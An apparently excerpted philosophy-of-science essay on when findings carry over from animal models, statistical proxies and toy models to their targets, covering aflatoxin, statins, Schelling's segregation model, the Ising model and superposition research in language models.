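The nineteenth-century physiologist Claude Bernard held that poisons and medicines act on people as they act on animals, except in degree. LaFollette and Shanks reply that a list of similarities can't support such an inference unless the similarities are causally connected to the property researchers want to project from animals to people. They also require that no difference between the animal and the human would change the result, a condition they think animals often fail.

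One of LaFollette and Shanks's examples is phenol, which the body makes easier to excrete by attaching either sulphate or glucuronic acid to it. Humans process about 80 percent of it with sulphate and 12 percent with glucuronic acid, whereas the figures for rats are 45 and 40 percent. Pigs rely almost entirely on glucuronic acid, which cats are poor at using. All four species get rid of phenol, but inferring from this that they use the same mechanism would be what LaFollette and Shanks call the "modeller's functional fallacy".

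Evolutionary theory gives a general reason to expect such differences between species. *Causal Disanalogy I* (1996), a chapter of a book on animal experiments, points out that species under different pressures reach the same end by different means. Humans excrete waste nitrogen as urea, dissolved in a good deal of water. Birds could not easily carry that much water in flight, so they excrete nearly solid uric acid. A change in one organ also tends to require changes in others. Two species may therefore differ because one lacks a part that the other has (rats, for example, have no gall bladder), or because the same parts interact differently.

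Sharing most of the relevant mechanism with us doesn't ensure that an animal will respond as we do. Suppose two species share components a, b and c of a mechanism but differ in the rest. A drug that acts on a, b and c will have the same effect in both only if those three work independently of the parts that differ. In a living body they often don't. According to figures that LaFollette and Shanks cite, even rats and mice gave the same result for only 70 percent of the substances tested for causing cancer. For cancer at a particular site in the body, they agreed 51 percent of the time.

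LaFollette and Shanks conclude that researchers can rule out a relevant difference between animals and people only by testing people, which they use animals to avoid. Researchers who know enough about humans to trust an animal result probably already know most of what they wanted to learn from it.

The evolutionary argument gives good reason to expect differences somewhere in the body. It does not show that any given mechanism differs, and LaFollette and Shanks accept that results in animals and humans sometimes agree. Their pessimism therefore depends on how researchers can find out whether a difference matters. If the only way is a controlled experiment on whole human beings, the reasoning is circular, because that experiment would already answer the question the animal study was meant to answer. But researchers can also study human cells, tissue samples and the medical records of people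 who have been exposed to a substance. Even if none of this evidence establishes that the substance causes a disease, it might show which animal is the better guide to its effects in humans.

### Comparing only some of the steps

Steel's method, *comparative process tracing*, makes use of such partial evidence. Researchers begin by working out the mechanism in the proxy, where they can experiment freely. Khosrowi represents the result as a chain of causes:

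C → X → A → Z → B → E → Y

C might be exposure to a chemical, Y might be a tumour, and the letters between them might stand for stages in what the body does to the chemical.

Researchers then ask at which stages the proxy and the target are likely to differ. They need background knowledge for this, such as which stages vary among species they have already studied. If the likely differences are at stages Z and E, for example, they compare the proxy and the target only at those stages.

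They may need to compare only E, because it comes later in the chain and any difference at Z that matters will also show up there. If the chemical changes E in human cells as it does in the animal's, then nothing at X, A, Z or B has blocked its influence, even if those stages differ between the two species.

The shortcut works only if E is a bottleneck, meaning that every route from C to Y passes through it, and if the link from E to Y also holds in the target. A comparison at E doesn't test that link, so researchers need other evidence for it.

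### Aflatoxin in rats, mice and people

Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a group of poisons made by moulds that grow on food. Experiments had shown that it causes liver cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. People who had eaten contaminated food also had more liver cancer than others, but many of them were infected with hepatitis B, which causes the disease too. Testing aflatoxin on volunteers would have been unethical. Simple reasoning from animals to humans could not settle the question either, because the conclusion would depend on whether a researcher chose rats or mice.

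The body processes aflatoxin in two phases. In the first, enzymes turn it into a reactive compound that can damage DNA. In the second, other enzymes neutralise that compound. Steel, whom Trott quotes, reports that the first phase is similar in mice, rats and humans, but faster in mice. Comparing only that phase would have suggested that mice were, if anything, more vulnerable. But mice neutralise the compound extremely well in the second phase, while rats and humans do not.

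Researchers also studied later steps in the process and found that, in the livers of living rats, the compound bound to guanine, one of the four chemical "letters" of DNA. Cells damaged in this way had unusually many mutations in which an adenine-thymine pair replaced a guanine-cytosine pair. The same type of mutation appeared in human cells exposed to the compound in the laboratory. It also appeared in activated oncogenes, genes that can drive tumour growth, in rats given aflatoxin, but not in untreated rats. Steel concludes that the rat is the better proxy for humans in this case.

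Researchers reached this conclusion without following the whole process from contaminated meal to tumour in any human, which is how Steel thinks they escaped the circle. According to Khosrowi, Julian Reiss has questioned whether they did, and the human evidence was substantial. Besides the cell experiments, population studies had found that aflatoxin was still linked to liver cancer after researchers allowed for hepatitis B. But the rats seem to have added evidence that the human studies lacked, by showing the complete process ending in cancer in a living animal. Researchers also learned from the rats which type of damage to look for in human cells.

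Steel's method supports a fairly modest conclusion here. *Comparative process tracing* (Russo, 2009), a review of his book, describes the theorem behind it. If X promotes Y in the proxy, and no other pathway there leads from X to a reduction in Y, then X also promotes Y in the target population as long as at least some of its members have the mechanism intact. This means that aflatoxin causes cancer in some people, but the theorem doesn't establish how many or how large their risk is. Trott suggests that the effect in rats might set a lower limit, because human cells showed more of the DNA damage than rat cells did. But he points out that the human cells were in a laboratory dish and the rat cells were in living rats, which might account for the difference.

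Claims that something is *safe* are harder to support in this way. One working pathway is enough to make aflatoxin dangerous, unless something else in the body counteracts it, but a drug is safe only if no pathway leads to harm. The part of the CD28 receptor outside the cell has the same sequence in humans and TeGenero's monkeys, and this looked like the decisive similarity. But the drug harmed humans through a pathway that the monkeys lacked, so no comparison of the pathway they shared would have revealed the danger.

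### Cholesterol, statins and other strategies

Comparative process tracing requires detailed knowledge of a mechanism, at least in the proxy, and researchers often have to decide whether a finding carries over before they have that knowledge. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* uses the history of statins, which lower cholesterol, to compare comparative process tracing with three other strategies.

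The least demanding strategy is *simple induction*, assuming that a finding carries over unless there is a reason to think otherwise. This is sometimes reasonable. Reiss (2018), in *Against external validity*, gives the example of parachutes, which prevent injury so effectively that differences in people's bone strength hardly matter. But Trott, drawing on Steel's discussion, points out the odd consequence that the less researchers know about a proxy and its target, the easier the inference is to defend, because they have fewer reasons to expect a difference.

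Simple induction from rats would have led researchers to abandon statins early. In 1972 Akira Endo and his colleagues at the Japanese company Sankyo isolated the first statin, compactin. It blocks HMG-CoA reductase, an enzyme the liver needs to make cholesterol, and it worked very well in cultured mammalian cells, but it hardly changed blood cholesterol in rats. Sankyo more or less dropped the drug but let Endo continue to study how it worked.

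Endo's group found that rats respond to compactin by making more of the enzyme it blocks, which cancels out the drug's effect. This explained why compactin had failed in rats and implied that it should work in animals that do not compensate this way. The drug then lowered cholesterol in dogs and monkeys. Endo's explanation led to a prediction about other species that could have turned out false, which distinguishes it from the excuses researchers can always find for an unwelcome result. The explanation also gave a reason to expect a benefit in people with a particular inherited form of high cholesterol, who lack the rats' way of compensating.

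The second strategy is to look for *agreement across several species*. In 1913, Anitschkow reported that feeding cholesterol to rabbits was linked to atherosclerosis, the thickening and hardening of the arteries that leads to heart disease. Nobody then knew enough about the disease to compare its mechanism in rabbits and humans, but other researchers got the same result in other species. Each species differs from humans in its own way, so it would be a strange coincidence if those differences all produced the same misleading result. A mechanism that the animals share, and that humans may share too, is more likely.

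The strength of this reasoning depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of three species has a 30 percent chance of showing an effect that humans lack. If the errors are independent, all three species will be misleading only 2.7 percent of the time. If the errors all have the same source, such as an unnatural laboratory diet, all three will be misleading 30 percent of the time, and adding a fourth species from the same laboratory would make little difference.

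Species that are exceptions can be as informative as those that agree, because explaining why they differ shows researchers what to check for in humans. Rats and dogs did not develop atherosclerosis as readily as rabbits when researchers fed them cholesterol, yet dogs were later found to be a good proxy for the effect of compactin on blood cholesterol. Even within cholesterol research, whether the dog is a good model for heart disease depends on what is being studied.

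The third strategy relies on *shared ancestry*. If many related species have a trait, they probably inherited it from a common ancestor, and another descendant of that ancestor probably has it as well. Levy and Currie's specimen view rests partly on this kind of inference, which can work even between species as distantly related as yeast and humans. Yeast makes ergosterol where humans make cholesterol, but it uses similar chemical steps and has two genes related to the human gene for HMG-CoA reductase. In 2013 Maciejak and colleagues tested four statins on three strains of yeast, one of which carried the human gene. The cells compensated by increasing the activity of many other genes, which agreed with experiments on human cells.

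LaFollette and Shanks argue that shared ancestry is no reason to expect two species to respond the same way to a chemical, and they call this inference the "modeller's phylogenetic fallacy". Their aflatoxin example supports them, since rats respond to it more like monkeys than like mice. Their phenol example is weaker. They say that pigs are our closer relatives but that humans process phenol more like rats. Biologists now place rodents closer to us than pigs, so the phenol result is what we would expect from ancestry.

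Shared ancestry is better evidence about the parts of a mechanism than about its overall effect. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* explains this by *masking*, which can occur when a drug affects an outcome through two pathways and one cancels or reverses the effect of the other. Knowing that humans and yeast share one of the pathways therefore isn't enough to predict what a statin will do to a patient. Rats also have HMG-CoA reductase, and compactin blocks it, but the extra enzyme masked the effect.

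On this comparison, a strategy is more reliable the more directly it establishes that the mechanisms are alike. That seems right as a general ranking, but it doesn't settle how much evidence is enough, which depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, the World Health Organization recommended some treatments based on animal results alone, because leaving patients untreated was certain to be catastrophic. A company that wants to give a new drug to healthy volunteers can't use that justification.

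### The transport formula

Sometimes researchers know why an effect varies and can correct for it. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, who developed a mathematical theory of when causal findings carry over, call the simplest rule of this kind a *transport formula*:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

Here x is a treatment, y is an outcome such as recovery, and z is a characteristic that affects how well the treatment works. P is a probability in the population that researchers studied, P* is a probability in the target population, and the vertical bar means "given". The expression do(x) means that someone sets the treatment to x, as an experimenter does. When people choose for themselves, those who choose a treatment may differ from those who don't. Σ_z means the sum of the expression after it over all values of z.

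Researchers measure the outcome of the treatment separately in each group, then average the results, weighting each group by how common it is in the target.

Suppose that a drug helps people who carry a certain genetic trait and does nothing for anyone else. In the study, 60 percent of carriers recover with the drug and 40 percent without it, a benefit of 20 percentage points. Among people without the trait, 40 percent recover either way. In a target population where 80 percent carry the trait, the share who would recover with the drug is

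0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%

Without the drug, it is 40 percent, so the benefit is 16 points. Where only 30 percent carry the trait, the same calculation gives

0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 40% = 46%

and the benefit is 6 points. If half the people in the original study were carriers, the average benefit there was 10 points. Anyone who simply copied that figure would have expected too little in the first population and too much in the second.

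The calculation needs no experiment in the target, only a count of how many people there carry the trait. But it is correct only if carriers in the target recover as often as carriers in the study, both with the drug and without it, and the same holds for people without the trait. If age also changes how well the drug works, and the target population is older, then z must include age too. All the characteristics in z must be ones people have before treatment, because the drug could otherwise change which group they belong to.

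The study must also include every group that exists in the target. This requirement alone rules out applying the formula to the minocycline experiments. All the mice had the SOD1 mutation, so if z is that mutation, the experiments provide no value for the term covering patients without it, which carries more than 98 percent of the weight. Even for the other term, we would have to assume that a mouse with the mutation responds like a person with it. The formula is much easier to apply when both populations are human.

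### Treatments the target has never had

Economists use the same idea to predict what a policy will do in a new place. Khosrowi discusses a version by Hotz, Imbens and Mortimer (2005) and argues that it is still circular. Reweighting corrects only for differences in how common each characteristic is. Populations can also differ in how much a characteristic matters, or in whether the treatment can affect the outcome at all.

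He writes the effect of a one-unit increase in a treatment X as

effect = β + γW

where W is the characteristic, β is the part of the effect that does not depend on it, and γ is how much the effect grows with each unit of W. In the drug example, W is 1 for carriers and 0 for everyone else, β is 0, and γ is 20 points. Suppose that γ is only 10 in the target, perhaps because people there eat something that interferes with the drug. The benefit where 80 percent carry the trait is then 8 points, and the formula's answer of 16 is twice as large as it should be. γ can even change sign. Khosrowi imagines that extra tutoring helps pupils get more out of school in one place, while in another their classmates look down on anyone who needs it, and they lose confidence and do worse.

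To use the formula, researchers therefore need to know that γ is the same in both populations. The most direct test is to give the treatment to people in the target population, some with the characteristic and some without. But that experiment would also measure the effect they wanted to predict.

Comparative process tracing is meant to justify a transferred claim by showing that the mechanisms in the model and the target match. Khosrowi thinks it worked for aflatoxin partly because people had already eaten contaminated food and developed cancer. Researchers wanted to know whether the food had caused the cancer, which he calls *attributive* extrapolation. In *predictive* extrapolation, the target has never received the treatment, so there are no effects to trace.

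He illustrates the difference with insecticide-treated bed nets, which reduce malaria if people hang them over their beds, but which people in some places have used for fishing. Suppose a charity wants to know whether free nets would help in a region where nobody has ever had one. Statistics from the region can't show whether people who receive nets hang them up, or whether those who do get less malaria. The charity could hand out some nets and observe the results, but it wants an answer without running that experiment.

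This is a strong objection to relying on statistics from the target alone, but it is weaker against process tracing in general, because researchers can often test one link of the chain separately. Khosrowi himself suggests catching mosquitoes in the region to see whether the insecticide kills them, and asking people what they would do with a net. People may be wrong about their own behaviour, or say whatever will get them a free net, so he recommends checking their answers against other sources. Such evidence won't give the size of the effect, but it could justify using the formula to estimate it. Biologists have an advantage because they can expose human cells to a drug that no person has taken, although cells in a dish can't show every effect on a body.

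### Analogy, and changing the target

The philosopher Francesco Guala is less convinced that extrapolation needs a special method. He has described it as reasoning by analogy: if two systems show the same effect and a certain factor causes it in one, that factor probably causes it in the other, provided the systems are similar in the relevant ways. According to Russo, Guala treats the claim that they are similar enough as an empirical hypothesis, and Steel objects that this doesn't remove the circularity. If researchers can't test the target directly, they still need to know how they could confirm such a hypothesis.

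Guala (2010), in *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing*, replies that Steel's method is similar in spirit to his own but worked out in more detail. Steel has conceded that process tracing is a form of analogical reasoning. Their remaining disagreement is fairly small. Guala holds that researchers may sometimes extrapolate without tracing a process. The early experiments on cholesterol look like an example, since they gave some reason to expect the same effect in humans before anyone understood the mechanism.

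Reiss reports that Guala now asks only for similarity in the respects that are relevant according to current background knowledge. This is more realistic than requiring similarity in every relevant respect, which no animal could have. But under this standard, a well-supported analogy can still fail because of something nobody had thought to check, as the one between TeGenero's monkeys and humans did.

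Guala's most distinctive suggestion is to change the target so that it resembles the proxy. In the early 1990s the US Federal Communications Commission planned to auction licences to broadcast on parts of the radio spectrum. The possible rules were too complicated for economists to predict bidders' behaviour from theory, so experimenters tested different rules in the laboratory. The commission then ran the real auction under the rules that had worked best, and the results were as expected.

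Designing the target to resemble the proxy avoids part of the circle, because people who design an institution, such as an auction, know how it works without having to investigate it. They still can't control every difference, since real bidders have more money at stake than laboratory volunteers. The approach is also of little use when nobody can redesign the target. Doctors can't change patients to match the animals in a study, although they could at first restrict a drug to the patients who most resemble the animals it helped.

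### Starting from the target

Reiss thinks researchers should begin with a hypothesis about the target, such as that vinyl chloride causes liver cancer in humans, and ask what evidence they would need to establish it. Some of that evidence may come from animals, but animal evidence has no privileged position. Researchers who ask whether a result "has external validity" start in the wrong place, in his view, because they first establish a claim about the proxy and then look for a way to extend it.

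He suspects that researchers take the detour through a proxy because they trust controlled experiments more than other methods, and he uses a simple calculation to show how much this asks of the proxy. Let q be the probability that a claim about the proxy is true after a good experiment, r the probability that the claim carries over to the target, and p the probability that the best available study of the target itself could give to the claim. On these assumptions, the detour is worthwhile only if

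q × r > p

If r is 0.85, which Reiss considers generous, and p is 0.7, then q has to be above about 0.82, so an excellent mouse experiment can be worth less than a mediocre study of people.

That warning is useful, but the calculation treats the two kinds of evidence as alternatives, and researchers can combine them, as they did for aflatoxin. The population studies left some possibility that other factors caused the liver cancer, and the rat experiments could not show what happens in people, but each made the other more convincing.

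Reiss describes how animal results can support a hypothesis about humans without anyone having to judge whether the animal is a good model. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) has stated that every known human carcinogen that scientists have tested adequately in animals has caused cancer in at least one species. If a chemical causes cancer in humans, we should therefore expect it to cause cancer in some animal, so a positive animal test is evidence for the hypothesis that it causes cancer in humans. This reasoning contradicts the first premise of the circle, because it requires no evidence that the animal and the human work alike.

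But such evidence can be very weak. LaFollette and Shanks cite a comparison in which 19 of 20 chemicals that probably do not cause cancer in humans did cause it in rats. Suppose this false positive rate is typical, every human carcinogen also tests positive, and 10 in every 100 chemicals are human carcinogens. About 95 of the 100 would then test positive, but only 10 of those would be human carcinogens. A positive test would raise the probability that a chemical is a human carcinogen from 10 percent to about 10.5 percent. Reiss accepts that such support does not justify the hypothesis by itself. Researchers also have to rule out other explanations of the evidence.

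Animal results can help with that by making the hypothesis more specific. Rats and mice exposed to vinyl chloride developed angiosarcoma of the liver, a cancer so rare that few other things could account for a cluster of cases. Researchers later found the same cancer in people exposed to the chemical. Those human cases justified the conclusion that vinyl chloride causes the cancer in people, after the animal studies had shown which cancer to look for. LaFollette and Shanks could accept this reasoning, since it uses animals as a source of hypotheses.

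Reiss's approach works best when human cases exist. For a new drug there are none, and someone has to decide whether to give it to the first volunteer. It is still good advice to start by asking what the drug will do to people, and following it might have led TeGenero to study human immune cells more closely. But part of the answer will have to come from animals, so the company needs some reason to think the animals respond as people do.

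IARC's rules, which Reiss quotes, allow for such a reason. The agency can classify a substance as "probably carcinogenic to humans" even when the human evidence is inadequate, if there is sufficient evidence from animals and strong evidence that the cancer arises through a mechanism that also operates in people. This is close to what Steel recommends. Reiss surveyed many of the agency's reports and found that animal evidence had very rarely moved a substance into that category. He thinks it could count for more if scientists had better general principles linking cancer in animals to cancer in humans.

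## What toy models can establish

When a stunt planner models a car as a sphere, the sphere obeys the same laws of mechanics as the car. The economist Thomas Schelling modelled a segregated city with two kinds of counter on a board. The counters have no incomes, landlords or history, so it is much harder to see how anyone could learn about a real city such as Chicago from them.

### Schelling's counters

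Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, starts with a row of 70 counters, 35 each of two kinds, in random order. A counter is "content" if at least half of its eight nearest neighbours, four on each side, are of its own kind. Counters near the ends have fewer neighbours. A discontented counter moves to the nearest place where it would be content, squeezing between two others. The counters take turns from left to right, and no move takes later moves into account.

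If we write A and B for the two kinds, Schelling's row begins

ABAAABBABAABB…

The first B has five neighbours, and only one of them is a B. It therefore moves right, past six counters, which gives

AAAABBABBAABB…

The B that moved now has four Bs among its eight neighbours, which is just enough for it to stay. The move also left four As together at the end of the row and added a B to a place that already had several, so other Bs are now more likely to stay or move there.

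At the start, 26 of the 70 counters were discontented. After each of these had had its turn, eight others had become discontented, and once those eight had moved, every counter was content. The row then consisted of six blocks, each containing between 6 and 16 counters of a single kind. On average, 81.5 percent of a counter's neighbours were of its own kind, although the rule required only 50 percent, and 30 counters had no neighbours of the other kind.

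The rule about neighbours does not make this outcome inevitable, since a perfectly mixed row, ABABAB, would also satisfy the rule for every counter. The blocks form because each move changes the surroundings of other counters. Working by hand, Schelling got similar results with 138 counters on a board of 13 by 16 squares. In one run, the share of neighbours of the same kind rose from about half to about four-fifths. Later versions often require only about 30 percent of a counter's neighbours to be of its own kind and still produce segregation.

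Schelling's segregation model shows that a city can become segregated even if its residents don't strongly prefer their own group, provided that people could behave roughly as the model's counters do. This one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that segregation requires strong preferences. It also means that nobody can tell from a segregated map alone how strong the residents' preferences are.

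A map of a segregated city does not show that its residents' preferences are mild. Schelling left out organised discrimination and the separation of rich from poor, and he acknowledged that his own subject, segregation arising from individual choices, might rank only in "third place" behind them as a social concern. To conclude that mild preferences segregated Chicago, a researcher would need evidence that its residents had such preferences, that they were free to act on them, and that the city would have been less segregated without those preferences.

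Schelling's model shows that even mild preferences for neighbours of one's own group can segregate a city, but the evidence suggests that real preferences are often stronger. *Realizing Racial and Ethnic Neighborhood Preferences?* reviews surveys in which white Americans tend to favour mostly white neighbourhoods, while Black Americans prefer evenly mixed ones. *Ingroup preferences, segregation, and intergroup contact in neighborhoods and civic organizations* (Dederichs, Franken and colleagues, 2025) reports three large experiments on how people choose neighbourhoods and clubs, and describes the preferences found for one's own group as powerful. Strong preferences can also segregate a city, but that was clear without Schelling's model.

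An online notebook entry, *The Schelling Model* (2012), calls the model extremely beautiful but says that it has "absolutely nothing to do with" the origins of racial segregation in America. The evidence above doesn't support so strong a claim, because preferences may have contributed alongside discrimination, though the model is not evidence that they did.

### How possibly and how actually

In DEKI's terms, much depends on the key. Sullivan's *Do ML models represent their targets?* describes one that James Nguyen has proposed for this model. In the model, segregation follows almost inevitably from a precise rule. The key turns this into the weaker and vaguer claim that a city whose residents have weak preferences about their neighbours' race is *susceptible* to segregation. This could be true of Chicago even if laws and lenders segregated it, just as a dry forest is susceptible to fire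 even if loggers cut it down first. With Nguyen's key, the model is accurate, but it doesn't explain why any particular city is segregated.

Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, distinguish two kinds of understanding that people can get from toy models. Someone has *how-actually* understanding if they grasp an explanation whose assumptions are at least approximately true of the target. They have *how-possibly* understanding if they grasp what could produce the phenomenon, without knowing whether it did.

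Which kind a model gives depends largely on whether it is based on a well-confirmed theory. A model of the solar system that contains only the Sun and one planet, for example, is based on Newton's mechanics. The model predicts an elliptical orbit, and astronomers can use the same theory to add the other planets and calculate how much difference they make. Reutlinger and colleagues call such a model *embedded*. The stunt planner's sphere is also embedded, since mechanics justifies her limit key.

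Schelling's model is *autonomous*, because there is no comparable theory of cities from which to work out what happens when landlords and incomes are added. Nobody has shown that these omitted factors make no difference, and for income it seems unlikely. The model might still describe what preferences would do if no other cause interfered, but applying that to a real city requires knowing how the causes combine, which is what such a theory would help explain. Reutlinger and colleagues conclude that some autonomous models, including Schelling's, give only how-possibly understanding, and they leave open whether others give more.

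How-possibly understanding can still be a useful starting point. In 2000, Drăgulescu and Yakovenko modelled an economy as a crowd of agents whose only property is money, which they exchange much as gas molecules exchange energy when they collide. The model reproduces the general shape of the income distribution in many real economies. Other researchers then let the agents save some of their money at each exchange, and the fit improved.

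Adding detail makes a model harder to understand, though. The sociologist Peter Hedström built a model of youth unemployment in Stockholm with 87,924 agents, whose ages, family circumstances and work histories came from real data. It is more realistic than Schelling's checkerboard model, but too complex for anyone to work out in their head why it behaves as it does.

### Magnets and boiling liquids

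For some toy models in physics, there is a good argument that the missing details really don't matter. The *Ising model* is a grid of points, each of which carries a "spin" s that is either +1 (up) or −1 (down). Its energy is

E = −J Σ sᵢsⱼ

where the sum covers all pairs of neighbours and J is a positive constant, so neighbours that match lower the energy. Heat disturbs this order. Above a critical temperature T_c, the ups and downs balance out. Below it, most spins point the same way and the grid is magnetised. Just below T_c, the magnetisation M follows the rule

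M ∝ (T_c − T)^β

In three dimensions, the *critical exponent* β is about 0.326.

The same grid can represent a fluid if "up" means that a cell contains a molecule and "down" means that it is empty. In a sealed vessel, liquid and vapour become more alike as the temperature rises, until the difference vanishes at a critical point (31°C for carbon dioxide). Close to that point, the difference in their densities shrinks according to the same rule as the magnet's magnetisation, with the same β. When the temperature gets ten times closer to its critical value, both quantities fall by a factor of 10^0.326, or about 2.1. Stanley (1999), in *Scaling, universality, and renormalization*, notes that the model covers both the liquid-gas critical point and magnets whose atoms line up along one axis.

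Physicists call this agreement *universality* and explain it by *renormalisation*. In one version, they divide the grid into blocks and replace each block with a single spin, for instance by majority vote. This gives a coarser grid with slightly different forces between its spins, and they repeat the step many times. Suppose two materials differ in some microscopic detail, such as a weak force between more distant atoms, and each step halves the effect of this detail. After ten steps, less than a thousandth of the effect remains. The materials are then almost indistinguishable at large scales, which determine the exponents near the critical point. Systems that converge to the same point under this procedure belong to the same *universality class*.

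The critical exponent β depends on a system's number of dimensions and on the directions in which its spins can point. It is 1/8 in the two-dimensional Ising model, and it has a different value in magnets whose atomic spins can point in any direction. The critical temperature also depends on the material. A physicist can therefore use a three-dimensional Ising model to predict the exponent for carbon dioxide, but not its critical temperature.

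There is some dispute about how much this procedure explains. Franklin argues that the block-by-block version does not adequately explain universality, but that a version based on field theory does.

### Does the model explain anything?

*Minimal Model Explanations* (Batterman and Rice, 2014) argues from such cases that a model of this kind explains through an account of why the details that distinguish real systems are irrelevant, rather than through features it shares with those systems.

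Batterman and Rice's main example is a model of flowing liquid in which particles hop around a grid of hexagons. Real molecules don't move this way, but when researchers average over many particles, the flow through a pipe has the right profile, fastest in the middle and slowest at the walls. Batterman and Rice think that listing the features the grid shares with water leaves three questions unanswered: why those features are necessary for the behaviour, why the other details are irrelevant, and why such different systems share those features at all. They argue that renormalisation answers all three.

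The philosopher Marc Lange raised three objections to Batterman and Rice's account in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"* (2015). If the grid explains the water because both belong to the same universality class, then the water should explain the grid equally well, yet scientists don't explain simple models by pointing to messy real systems. Membership of the class also looks like a shared feature, and Batterman and Rice reject explanations based on shared features. Finally, an explanation of a liquid's flow that relies on a symmetry isn't incomplete just because it leaves the symmetry's origin unexplained.

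*Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* defends Batterman and Rice by arguing that Lange has mistaken what they want to explain. They want to explain why many different systems behave alike, and neither the grid nor the water explains the other. This deals with the asymmetry but concedes much of the toy model's explanatory role, because the explanation now comes from the mathematics that sorts systems into classes, and the toy model is only one member of a class.

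In the same defence, the reply to Lange's third objection is that no one would otherwise know that the match between grid and water was more than a coincidence. That seems right for someone who wants to carry over a finding. An engineer who has seen the grid reproduce one flow needs a reason to trust it for the next.

Lange's point about common features is harder to answer. Batterman and Rice themselves say that the systems in the class share locality (particles affect only what is near them), conservation and symmetry. The grid therefore represents water accurately in these respects, even if its particles hardly resemble molecules. Batterman and Rice can still say that renormalisation shows that these features are the ones that matter. However, *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation* (2018) argues that renormalisation cannot answer their three questions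 by itself.

Universality can justify an inference from a model to its target, whoever is right about explanation. *Universality and Modeling Limiting Behaviors* proposes that scientists may use an idealised model to explain a target when both are in the same universality class. They need evidence of this, such as measured exponents that agree with the predicted ones. Nobody has comparable evidence that Schelling's model of segregation, in which counters move on a board, is in the same class as Chicago. The model still produces segregation after many changes to its rules, but this doesn't show that landlords are irrelevant to segregation in Chicago.

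### Superposition in a small network

In recent work on language models, researchers built a toy model first and then looked for the same effect in the target. At each stage of processing, a language model represents text as a list of numbers, and the length of the list is its number of *dimensions*. Researchers had noticed that a single number in the list, the output of one "neuron", often responds to several unrelated things. One possible reason is *superposition*, in which the model stores more *features*, or properties of its input, than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction that overlaps slightly with the others.

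Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), at the AI company Anthropic, showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that this can happen. Their network takes in n numbers, one for the strength of each feature, squeezes them into a shorter list of m numbers, and tries to reconstruct the originals:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the input, h is the shorter list and x′ is the reconstruction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights W and constants b to reduce the squared errors, with larger penalties for errors on more important features.

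The simplest case has two features and one dimension. The network stores h = x₁ − x₂ and reconstructs the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). If only the first feature is present, with strength 0.8, the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which is correct. If only the second is present, with the same strength, h is −0.8 and the outputs are 0 and 0.8, which is also correct. The scheme fails only when both are present. For example, strengths of 0.8 and 0.5 are reconstructed as 0.3 and 0.

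Sharing the dimension between the two features reduces error if they are rare. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, and its strength, when present, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A network that shares the dimension has an average squared error of p²/3, while one that stores only the first feature and always outputs the average for the second has an error of p/3 − p²/4. Sharing gives the smaller error whenever p is below 4/7, and when p is 0.1 its error is about one-ninth as large.

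Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions and found that it stored more of them when each was absent more often. When all the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

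This was a how-possibly result, like Schelling's. The researchers had chosen the features and decided how rare they would be, so finding out whether a language model has features of this kind required studying language models.

### What turned up in language models

The central claim, that networks store more features than they have dimensions, has the best support. For the words a model can produce, counting is nearly enough to show this. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 768 dimensions and a vocabulary of 50,257 words and word pieces, so the directions that represent them have to overlap. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) adapted the toy model to predict how the overlaps and the resulting errors shrink as dimensions are added. Their prediction was quantitative, so it could easily have proved wrong, but they found roughly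 the predicted pattern in four families of language models. This result may help explain scaling laws.

The evidence is less direct for features inside the model. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, examined models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In the early layers, they found combinations of neurons that picked out phrases such as "social security", although each neuron also responded to many other things. Some neurons in the middle layers seemed to represent only a single feature. Superposition therefore appears to be common in some parts of a language model and less common in others.

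The toy model's regular geometry has carried over less well. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that some models arrange the days of the week in a circle and use it to work out, for instance, which day comes two days after Monday. The circle looks like the toy model's pentagon, but it puts the days in order, whereas the pentagon only keeps unrelated features apart. Because of that order, no single direction captures what the model has stored.

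Researchers also hoped to recover the individual features. Their main tool, the *sparse autoencoder*, is a second network that rewrites a model's list of numbers as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. If the model stores rare features in superposition, each entry in the longer list should correspond to one of them. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to 512 neurons in a very small language model and obtained more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences and legal language.

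*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) then extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers turned it up, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This is better evidence than a plausible label, because it shows that the feature affects what the model writes. However, the list of features was far from complete. Sonnet could name all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of them.

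Later tests gave more reason to doubt that the features found by sparse autoencoders show what a model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to language models with random parameters, and the features scored about as well on a standard automatic test of interpretability as those from trained models. A feature that is easy to label may therefore reflect the text or the method rather than anything the model has learned. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders twice on the same model and data, changing only the random starting point. For one large autoencoder, only 30 percent of the features matched.

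Sparse autoencoders have also given disappointing results in practice. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, tried to detect harmful requests from a model's internal activations. Simple classifiers that used the activations directly did better than classifiers that used sparse autoencoder features, especially on unfamiliar kinds of request, and the team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority in its research.

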